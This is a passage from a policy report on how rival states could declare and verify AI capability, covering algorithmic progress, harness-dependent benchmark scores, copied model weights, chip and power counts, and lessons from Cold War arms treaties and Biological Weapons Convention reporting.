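| 3 | Text prediction, pre-training only | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 | Test scores of leading models | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 16 | Catch-up, median | not applicable | 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 60 | Catch-up, weighted average | not applicable | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

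The last two rows are alarming if taken literally, because sixteen H100s at full speed would perform 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in four weeks and 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> in two days. The second figure is too uncertain to plan on, since the yearly rates at different ability levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, which suggests a very noisy method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall estimate of 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. Readers who commented on it pointed out that newer developers train with the tests in mind, and that reasoning models earn part of their score by using more compute when they run. Fast catch-up is still believable, however, because the Chinese company Alibaba released two of its Qwen models seven and a half months apart, and the later one scored higher with about a tenth of the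 training compute.

Other summaries give lower or middling estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

All of these figures count software progress separately from hardware growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that much of this software progress depends on hardware. They removed recent years' improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, whereas earlier work had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Much of the remainder seems to come from the switch to the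 Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach, so developers with little compute would have gained much less from it.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, chips are a better proxy for capability than the yearly factors suggest, since a state that can't add hardware will also improve its software more slowly. But they experimented with no more than about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup>, and did not test gains from post-training. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that models improved in the year before it wrote with little growth in training compute. Better data may explain that improvement more easily than the argument does.

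### One model, two scores

A model's capability can also change after training without any change to its weights. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which makes a series of tests of general reasoning, published two scores for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on its ARC-AGI-3 test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same day.

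ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes between moves. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows too long. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap is wider when the setting is the same. At "high" effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it reached 96.7% with those features, 34 points above its best result without them.

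The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the games that Astra solved both with and without OpenAI's features, the runs with them used about half as many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). So a rival who tracked compute would have seen the higher score achieved with less compute.

OpenAI had an interest in this finding. Two months earlier, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two changes raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction too. The jump probably won't be as large on every task, because the standard harness made the model forget its own plans and memory helps in these games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes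 how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. A defence ministry could make the same mistake with a rival's declared score.

Some later gains do come from changing the weights. Epoch AI's survey of the literature roughly estimates that a single technique applied after the main training run usually improves a model by the same amount as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Arvon's ten days of extra training on intrusion tasks would be an example of such a technique.

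### Capability that arrives as a file

A state can also gain capability from a model it didn't train. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and was trained with 3% of the compute. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best existing one. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, which its owner can try to restrict.

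A state that copies a model's weights gains the model's full capability at once. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, and notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on only a few. If Belmark stole Arvon's best model, Belmark's chip count would not change. Arvon might not know about the theft, and would then keep judging Belmark by its hardware. Belmark could not easily fix this by promising to delete the weights because, as Barnett argues, it may be impossible to prove to another state that no copy remains.

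Often nobody needs to steal a model, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Such models are called open-weight. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI judged that any capability appearing at the frontier would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Scher and colleagues separately estimated that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Both estimates concern general ability and are drawn mostly from test scores, so the lag in a particular skill such as intrusion could be shorter or longer.

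Training an open-weight model doesn't always require a giant site. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Two thousand H100s running at a third of full speed could do that much arithmetic in about ten weeks, and the chips would cost a little over $60 million at 2025 prices. A hidden data centre of that size would be much harder to find than one with 100,000 chips.

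### What a hardware figure can bound

Hardware still matters. Somebody has to train the strongest model before anyone can copy or distil it, and being first takes compute for many experiments as well as the final run. A state with 500 chips is very unlikely to train such a model on its own. Hardware also limits how many copies of a model can run at once, so a thief with a few hundred chips has the same model as the victim but can run far fewer copies.

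Suppose Belmark has checked that Arvon owns 50,000 H100-equivalents and rents none abroad. Over a year they could perform at most

50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 31.5 million ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

This is a true upper bound on how much arithmetic Arvon can do, and no ingenuity can raise it. To bound the models Arvon could train, Belmark also has to assume a rate of algorithmic progress, and assuming 6 times a year instead of 3 makes a fourfold difference after two years. Even then, the bound covers only models that Arvon trains itself.

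The same count also limits how many copies of a model Arvon can run at once. If each copy needs eight chips, the maximum is 6,250. This limit applies only to that model on that date, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability keeps falling. It should reassure a rival that mainly fears large numbers of AI agents, such as thousands attacking many networks at the same time, much more than a rival that fears one exceptionally capable system.

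A chip count is nearly useless as a lower bound on a state's AI capability. Arvon's chips may be serving banks and hospitals, or its engineers may be using them badly. The best open-weight models give a better lower bound, since any state with a few suitable chips can run them. That bound is about the same for a state with 500 chips as for one with 50,000, and Epoch AI estimates that it trails the frontier by less than a year.

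Small declarations are therefore easy to misread. If Belmark truthfully declares 500 chips, Arvon can conclude that Belmark won't train a frontier model this year, but not that it doesn't already have one. With a stolen copy of the eight-chip model, Belmark could run about sixty copies at once, day and night.

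## Choosing a unit when software can be copied freely

The number of chips a state has limits how many copies of a model it can run, but chips are only one possible unit of account, meaning the thing a declaration counts. Earlier arms negotiators mostly chose units the other side could see, and their numbers did not always grow with the threat the other side feared.

### Launchers and warheads

On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for long-range missiles for five years. This Interim Agreement was one of the first to come out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Both governments feared the warheads, but they counted launchers so that each could check the terms by national technical means, without entering the other's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. A satellite can photograph a missile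 silo but not a missile in a warehouse.

Meanwhile, the United States concentrated on fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Older Minuteman missiles carried one warhead, and the Minuteman III carried three. By 1975 the United States had put 550 Minuteman IIIs into existing silos, which added 1,100 warheads without adding launchers or breaking the agreement.

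In November 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a framework for their next arms treaty, SALT II. Each could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with a separate limit of 1,320 on systems with multiple warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. By one calculation from the time, the Soviet Union could still have increased the warheads on its silo-based missiles from 1,410 to 6,700 or more under these limits, by replacing most of its 1,410 missiles with larger ones.

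The *SALT II Treaty* of 1979, which the United States never ratified, counted every launcher of a type tested with multi-warhead missiles as if it held such a missile. Its definition of a land-based launcher covers only those for missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the mainland borders of the United States and the Soviet Union. Negotiators argued for years over whether a Soviet bomber that the Americans called Backfire was heavy enough to count.

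START, signed in 1991, limited warheads but counted them by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. New START counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, and counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*. It thus took 38 years after the freeze for a treaty to count the actual warheads that states feared, and that count depended on inspectors who could look inside a missile.

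A launcher count stayed accurate and easy to check, but it became less useful because engineers could change the number of warheads per launcher. This can happen to any unit that states choose for its visibility. Both sides can keep improving whatever the unit leaves out, and a limit on the unit gives them a reason to do so.

### Counting tanks by quality

Choosing a unit was difficult in Europe because armies own many kinds of weapon. A Soviet text translated by the CIA (1976) gives a hypothetical example in which one side has twice as many tanks as the other, a third as many heavy guns and slightly fewer soldiers. According to the text, nobody could tell from these ratios alone which side was stronger.

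The US Army tried to solve this with the armoured division equivalent, which expresses any division as a fraction of an American armoured division. In June 1988 the Congressional Budget Office, which does research for the US Congress, set out how it worked. Each weapon gets a score against a reference weapon of the same kind. The M60A1 tank scores 1.00, the improved M60A3 1.11 and the newer M1 1.31. A division with 150 M60A3s and 150 M1s therefore has

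150 × 1.11 + 150 × 1.31 = 363

reference tanks. Each kind of weapon also has a weight for its importance in battle, which is 94 for tanks and about 4 for rifles and machine guns. The tanks contribute 363 × 94 = 34,122 points. After adding artillery, helicopters and everything else, the division in the example has 122,305 points. An American armoured division has 130,458, so this one is worth 0.94.

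By simple count, the Warsaw Pact could bring 121 divisions to central Europe against NATO's 72, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Measured in armoured division equivalents, the ratio fell to 1.5 to 1, or 75 against 49, because NATO's divisions were larger and generally had better weapons.

The weights were based on the pooled opinions of military experts. The scores, published in 1979, were nine years old when the Congressional Budget Office used them. The scores left out training, supply and terrain, and the thousandth tank counted as much as the first. The Congressional Budget Office thought the method was useful for comparing forces before a war but not for predicting who would win.

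Rivals can score military forces similarly, though. The CIA's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Force Ratios in Central Europe* (1977) compared American scores with those in a classified Soviet document and found that planners on both sides saw the balance of divisions in about the same way. Still, the treaty that NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990 counted every tank as one, old or new. Inspectors can't verify an expert's opinion of a tank the way they can verify a count.

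Even a plain count needs agreed rules. NATO counted 16,424 of its own tanks in its figures from 1988 and 1989, while the Warsaw Pact counted 30,690 NATO tanks in its figures from January 1989. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the two sides had different counting procedures, for example for equipment in storage.

### Nine candidates for AI

Total processing performance, one of the candidates below, is a unit from American export rules. It equals a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.

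| Unit | What it measures | Who could check it | How a state could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Distinct systems that a state has trained | Almost nobody outside the developer | Give several variants one name |
| Weight files | Stored copies of models | Nobody, since copying leaves no visible trace | Copy the file after the declaration |
| Running copies | Copies at work on chips at a given moment | Inspectors with access to the operator's systems | Shut copies down before a visit and restart them later |
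| Chips | Pieces of AI hardware | Inspectors on site, helped by makers' sales records | Declare old chips and hide the best |
| Total processing performance | Computing speed, adjusted for number length | Inspectors, using published specifications | Buy chips with a low rated speed and a lot of memory |
| H100-equivalents | Computing speed on a common scale | Inspectors, once both sides agree on conversion rates | Argue for a low rate for its own chips |
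| FLOP used | Arithmetic done over a period | The operator, and a rival only with monitoring equipment | Split one large job into several |
| Megawatts | Electrical power that a site can draw | Satellites, for large sites | Install more efficient chips |
| Tokens per day | Text and other output from running models | The operator, from its own logs | Count cheap output from small models, or leave out hidden reasoning |

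A state could make the count of models more meaningful by declaring only those above a certain amount of training compute. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030, which would be a manageable number. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a model took fewer than some number of operations to train doesn't prove that the number has much to do with the danger. It makes the same point about test scores.

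Other states could in principle check a declaration of FLOP used by adding up the operations that the chips in a data centre performed. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors and devices that intercept data passing between chips, which could reveal work that the operator hadn't declared. Engineers haven't yet built or thoroughly tested many of these. The total also covers only past work, so a state that left half its chips idle last year could truthfully declare a low total and double its computing the next day.

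A data centre's power capacity is easier to check from outside than its chip count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which it equates to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,000 per megawatt. The largest known AI data centre at the time of one Epoch AI summary, built by Amazon for Anthropic, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, or about 640 per megawatt. A rival who knew only the power capacity could easily misjudge the number of chips by half.

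The next step, from power to output, is much less certain. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy needed for one output token at between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours, depending on the model. Suppose Belmark knows that Arvon's data centres draw 1,000 megawatts around the clock, which is 24 billion watt-hours a day. Arvon could be producing anywhere from 12 trillion to 240 trillion tokens a day.

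Even an exact token count would be hard to interpret. Developers split text into tokens differently, and a model that reasons clumsily uses more tokens, as GPT-6 Astra did with ARC Prize's standard harness.

### How many copies can run at once

A group of chips that holds one copy of a model's weights can work on many sessions at the same time. A session here is one conversation or one agent's task. If *H* is the number of H100-equivalents, *g* the number in each group and *s* the number of sessions that a group can serve, then

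sessions = (*H* ÷ *g*) × *s*.

Suppose Arvon has one million H100-equivalents and runs its best model on groups of eight, with each group serving 100 sessions. Its 125,000 groups can run 12.5 million sessions at once. If each session produces 20 tokens a second, the total is about 22 trillion tokens a day.

Suppose Arvon's engineers find a way to run a model of the same ability for a tenth of the compute. Each group can then serve 1,000 sessions, and the same chips run 125 million. Arvon's count of H100-equivalents is still one million, and its data centres draw about the same power. Sessions per group have changed as warheads per launcher did, but Arvon only had to install new software rather than build 550 new missiles.

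Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made this calculation in October 2025 and estimated that OpenAI had enough inference compute for about 7 million digital workers, though only for tasks that its model could already do. *Counting AGIs* makes the same calculation for future systems that could do any human job, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how much compute each system needs. If each needs little compute, there could be hundreds of millions of them, compared with 135 million full-time workers in the United States in 2024.

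The number of sessions depends on memory as well as computing speed. An agent on a long task has to keep a record of what it has read and done, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes how these records strain the fast memory attached to the chips. Two states with equal H100-equivalents could therefore run quite different numbers of agents. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American limits on exports to China, has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance but more memory.

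Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If Arvon's capacities had grown at the same rates, a declaration in H100-equivalents would have left out more than half of the growth in the number of agents Arvon could run.

### How fast running a model gets cheaper

Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI ability falls range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the estimates hold constant.

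The highest figures come from Epoch AI, which took older models' scores on six tests and looked for the cheapest later model that could match them. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4 beat its score on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.12 per million. Epoch AI calculated that the price of that level of ability fell 40-fold each year. Across all the levels it tried, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

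A price per token can mislead, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the cost of running a whole test on models with similar scores, released between April 2024 and November 2025. That cost fell about 5-fold a year on science questions and 12-fold on a mathematics test. The estimate for coding was also about 5-fold, but it rested on 13 data points and was too uncertain to rule out no fall. More recently, Epoch AI put the overall fall at 13-fold a year.

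Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in prices by looking at the whole market, not just the cheapest model at each level. Quality-adjusted list prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but didn't fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, though the token counts for this came from a single measurement in summer 2026.

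These figures are prices, so a rival estimating copies shouldn't use any of them directly. Only the part of the price drop that comes from software matters for the estimate. Some of the drop comes from competition that lowers profit margins, which doesn't let anyone run more sessions on the same chips. Some comes from better chips, which a count in H100-equivalents already includes.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate it by looking only at open-weight models. Any company can offer these, so sellers have little room to charge more than the cost of running them. Prices for these models fell 4- to 5-fold a year, or about 3-fold after removing the improvement in hardware prices. At the 3-fold rate, Arvon's 12.5 million sessions would become 37.5 million after one year and about 112 million after two. The tenfold gain in the example would take about 25 months, compared with 11 months at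 13-fold a year. The plausible range for the 3-fold figure is about 1.4 to 8, so after one year Arvon might have anywhere from 17 million to 100 million sessions.

These figures hold ability constant, but states will also want better models, and the best available model has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median list price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, but that prices for flagship, mid-range and cheap models followed very different paths. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimated that ability that was at flagship level 2 to 12 months earlier cost about 20% of the flagship price.

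If Arvon's next model needs five times as much compute per session, Arvon can run 2.5 million sessions of that model, many more sessions of the old one, or a mixture. Belmark can't work out the mixture from the number of chips.

### Number and ability

Hardware units are the most useful for estimating how much AI a state can run at once. H100-equivalents are probably the best of them, if the declaration also gives the memory attached to the chips, and megawatts give a rough check that a rival can make on its own. The number of running copies and tokens per day are closer to what a rival wants to know, but it would have to trust the operator's records or get access to them. Counts of models and weight files don't measure scale. If the declaration names a model, its date and the number of sessions per group, a rival can at least redo the calculation when it learns software has improved. It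 could also borrow the SALT II rule and assume that every group runs the most efficient software the other state is known to have.

None of the nine units measures how capable each copy is. Arvon's ten days of extra training on network intrusion made its model much better at that task, but the new weights are the same size and run on the same chips. Only the FLOP used would rise noticeably, and the increase would be small compared with the original training run.

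Running many copies of a model only partly makes up for low ability. If a model breaks into a certain kind of network once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. But copies share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is probably lower. And if the model can't do a necessary step at all, running more copies won't help.

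In theory, negotiators could weight copies by quality, as the US Army weighted divisions. They would need a scale on which one model is worth, say, 1.3 times another. Zhu's work suggests that this would be very difficult. He built a capability scale from 4,605 test scores, then removed six tests whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but under two of his three statistical methods, the distances between them changed enough to cut the part of the price fall that he attributed to rising capability by about half. Arvon and Belmark might therefore agree on whose model was better but not on whether one copy of it should count as 1.3 copies of the other's or as three.

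## What states declare under the Biological Weapons Convention

Diplomats were negotiating over biological agents, which can copy themselves, long before language models existed. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but set no numerical limits on agents. When its member states later began to exchange information, they reported on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants, but not on quantities of germs. Nearly forty years of these reports show how much declarations can achieve when states cannot count the weapons that worry them.

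### Why amounts don't work for germs

Suppose Arvon truthfully declares that it holds one milligram of a dangerous bacterium. If the bacterium doubles every half hour in a tank of nutrients, Arvon could have about a kilogram after ten hours, because twenty doublings multiply the amount by just over a million. Real cultures slow down as they use up their food, and making a weapon from one takes a lot more work, but Belmark would still learn almost nothing from the declared amount.

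A cap on stocks would fail for the same reason. A state could destroy all but one vial and regrow the rest when it wanted. If states banned the vial too, scientists could not develop vaccines or diagnostic tests.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, defines what it bans by purpose. In Article I each state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Quantity matters only as evidence of purpose. A tonne of anthrax spores is hard to explain as vaccine research, but the treaty sets no numerical limit. The BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) reaffirmed that Article I applies to all scientific developments relevant to the treaty, so it also covers germs made by methods that nobody had thought of when the treaty was signed in 1972.

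An outsider can't see a laboratory's purpose, because growing a virus to test a vaccine takes much the same equipment and staff as growing it for a weapon. The treaty also created no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

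### The six forms

At a review conference in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information each year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Scientific experts worked out the details in 1987, and another review conference expanded the system in 1991. In 2011 the parties simplified the forms, hoping that more states would fill them in, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of non-governmental organisations that follows the treaty. They also dropped form D, which covered contacts between scientists. *Confidence Building Measures*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists the six remaining forms. States submit them by 15 April for the previous calendar year.

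In the first part of Form A, a state lists its highest-containment laboratories, where staff handle the most dangerous germs, and gives their location, size, funding and type of work. In the second, it describes its biodefence programme, meaning research on protecting people against germ weapons, and gives details of the main facilities. An entry from Arvon might describe an institute with 400 square metres of high-containment space and 120 staff, 30 of them military, who work on vaccines against two named viruses.

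States use form B to report disease outbreaks that seem to depart from the normal pattern. Form C is about encouraging scientists to publish their results, and form E lists laws and regulations, such as export controls on germs. States use form F to describe any offensive or defensive biological programmes they have had since 1946. Form G covers plants that make vaccines for people. These plants are legal and mostly commercial, but a state could use similar equipment to grow germs for weapons.

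States report the number of facilities and people and the amount of floor space on these forms. These figures are crude proxies, since 400 square metres is enough for either permitted or prohibited work.

Diplomats in Geneva often avoid calling the reports declarations, because they reserve that word for the binding statements a verification treaty would require. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the reports were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to the automatic transcript in *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025). The reports are still declarations in the wider sense usual in arms control.

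### Who reports and who reads

Participation has grown slowly. Thirty states reported in 1987 and 71 in 2010, according to the disarmament consultant Ralf Trapp in an online debate run by the BioWeapons Prevention Project. The total first passed 100 in 2023, when 106 states reported, and reached a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 reports had arrived for that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit predicted a new record in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

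The treaty has 189 parties, so even in the record year about 40% of them did not report. By August 2025, 35 had never reported, down from 62 in 2020. Only 63, a third of the parties, had reported in each of the previous six years. About 65% of the states that had reported in 2025 let only other governments read their reports.

In most governments, the officials who prepare the annual reports seem to read other states' reports rarely, if ever. The Implementation Support Unit polled about 60 of these officials at a workshop in late 2024. Twenty-nine per cent said they never looked at other states' reports, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did and 7% did so regularly. The sample was small and probably did not include the intelligence analysts who might have most use for the reports.

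*BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reaches a similar conclusion about quality. It calls the system promising but finds that low participation, doubts about whether reports are complete and accurate, restricted access and a lack of analysis have limited it. The Support Unit publishes statistics on how many reports arrive but doesn't assess their contents. In 2025, a Swiss delegate asked it to start compiling factual information from the reports.

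Reports may be thin or missing for reasons other than bad faith. Feakes said that in many countries the responsible official has no legal authority to demand information from other bodies, and that some can't finish by April. Of the officials polled, 42% had been doing the job for only one or two years. Bhutan's delegation said the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not political will, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), one of the British analyst Richard Guthrie's daily accounts of the talks. A rival who receives an incomplete report usually can't tell whether the state is short of staff or hiding something.

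### The Soviet reports

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its work on biological weapons. Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, did much of the work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials did not believe them. The affair was one reason states wanted more information from one another by 1986, and it helps explain why they included unusual outbreaks in their declarations.

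Moscow joined the new exchange from the beginning, and a Russian delegate said in 2025 that his country had taken part every year since 1987. So for about five years, the Soviet government sent in annual reports that left out the biological weapons programme it was running, the largest in history.

The forms did not expose the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, revealed it when he defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately, and their experts visited several Soviet sites in January 1991, though their hosts kept them out of parts of the buildings. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the forms had caught no cheats, so a clean report was no evidence of compliance.

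In early 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty, and in April he ordered an end to it. He also said that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Form F, which covers past programmes, had been on the list for only a few months, and Russia used it that year to acknowledge offensive work. The form was of some use here because it gave a government that wanted to admit something a recognised place to do it, and gave other states a written record to compare with later statements.

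Russia's admission that its earlier reports were false didn't reassure its rivals for long, and they wanted to inspect for themselves. In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological institutes. American officials continued to complain that the Russian reports did not show what had become of the Soviet programme.

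### The failed protocol and the current talks

After the Soviet case, many governments wanted inspections. From 1995 negotiators worked on an addition to the treaty, called a protocol, that would have made declarations compulsory and allowed visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the American refusal ended the talks, although a number of delegates had wanted to continue (CBW Events, 2025).

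That September, The New York Times reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ plant made from commercial equipment, both to study the threat. The US government said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. Critics pointed out that it had not included them in its annual reports. Even if the American explanation was true, a foreign government that discovered the plant on its own would have had good reason to doubt that explanation.

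Verification stayed off the agenda for 21 years. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. Progress has been slow. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the delegations could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure in December 2025.

The working group made more progress in August 2026. By then, delegations had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft final report, either formally or in informal meetings. They finished the section on the annual reports and nearly finished the one on verification. Under the draft, a new working group would discuss verification, so inspections would still be some way off even if delegations agreed to it. Delegates disagreed over whether any eventual arrangements could be legally binding, and the American delegation raised questions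 about that wording, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran had objected most in recent sessions, although both say they want binding verification.

All of this is provisional, because no state has to keep to the agreed paragraphs if the whole report fails. The last session is due from 7 to 11 December 2026, and any one state could block the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (Guthrie, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, CBW Events, 2026).

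### The case for the forms

It is fairer to judge the reports by whether they reduce doubts between mostly honest states than by whether they catch cheats. Their supporters don't claim that they do, and Feakes told delegates that nobody had designed them to assess compliance.

One argument for annual reports is that they build a habit. Feakes said that the first report is the hardest and that states that manage one tend to continue. Nine states reported for the first time in the first eight months of 2025. A government that reports every year needs an official to handle the reports, a list of laboratories and a procedure, and it would need the same things for inspections if states ever agreed to them. Panama's delegate suggested that the forms could help inspectors decide where to go.

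According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), compiling a report also lets a government check whether it knows about all the relevant work on its territory. It also brings together ministries that don't normally talk to each other about biological weapons. It creates contacts abroad too, since experts from 22 states have helped others prepare their reports. The check on domestic work may be the most useful part of the exercise for states whose main problem is not knowing what their own laboratories are doing.

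The reports also give other states a baseline for questions. If Arvon listed 400 square metres of high-containment space last year and 900 this year, Belmark can ask what the new space is for and compare the answer with next year's form. This benefit is limited while so few officials read the reports. Discussing the reports collectively would help, and 77% of those polled saw value in doing so.

A baseline can't settle a serious accusation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Russia called a formal meeting under Article V, then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia in favour, while three members voted against and ten abstained. Russia now wants states to report their military biological work in other countries, which the forms don't cover. Whatever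 Russia's motives, this is a real gap, and an AI declaration that listed only the chips on a state's own territory would have the same one.

### Germs and weights compared

Model weights, like germs, are easy to copy, so counting weight files is as uninformative as counting vials. Arvon can make a thousand copies of a file faster than a laboratory can grow a culture.

Civilian and military work also look alike in both fields, even to someone inside the building. An AI company testing whether its model can break into a power grid has to draw out that ability as fully as possible, much as the American agencies built a germ plant to see whether others could build one. A state may truthfully declare this work defensive, but the staff who do it still learn how to attack.

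The third similarity is private ownership. Companies own many of the vaccine plants declared on form G, and the officials without legal authority whom Feakes describes face the problem that Triolo warned about for AI incidents.

A state can hide a biological weapons programme in a few ordinary buildings, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. Large-scale AI needs scarce chips and visible amounts of power, so rivals have some chance of noticing a large omission from an AI declaration. The Soviet Union's rivals had no such chance with its biological weapons programme until someone defected. But the chip and power demands of large-scale AI don't help rivals find a stolen copy of a model running on a few chips.

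On the other hand, weights are much easier to move than germs. Someone who steals a vial has to keep the germs alive, carry them across a border and find skilled people who can grow them without infecting themselves. Arvon's technician needed only a network connection, and the copy was exact. The difference has narrowed, because anyone can send a genetic sequence as a file and laboratories can now make some viruses from one, but the recipient still needs a laboratory. A state's list of where it keeps dangerous germs can stay roughly right for a year, while a list of where it keeps weights could be wrong within an hour.

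It matters at least as much that the forms support a ban, whereas no agreement forbids states from building powerful AI, even for war. A state that reports its biodefence work shows that it is keeping a promise, and other states know what a violation would look like. An AI declaration would instead describe things a state is allowed to have, and a rival could read an honest one as a display of strength.

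### Which forms would carry over

| Form | Nearest equivalent for AI | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1: high-containment laboratories | Sites that train or run the strongest models | Yes, and rivals could check the largest |
| A, part 2: biodefence programmes | Government and military AI programmes | Only in outline, since states would leave out secret work |
| B: unusual outbreaks | Serious AI incidents | Yes, if states agree on what counts |
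| C: publication of results | Published research and open-weight models | No |
| E: laws and regulations | Rules for AI developers | Yes, but with little reassurance |
| F: past programmes | Past work on AI for attacks | Not without a ban |
| G: vaccine plants | Large commercial data centres | Yes, above an agreed size |

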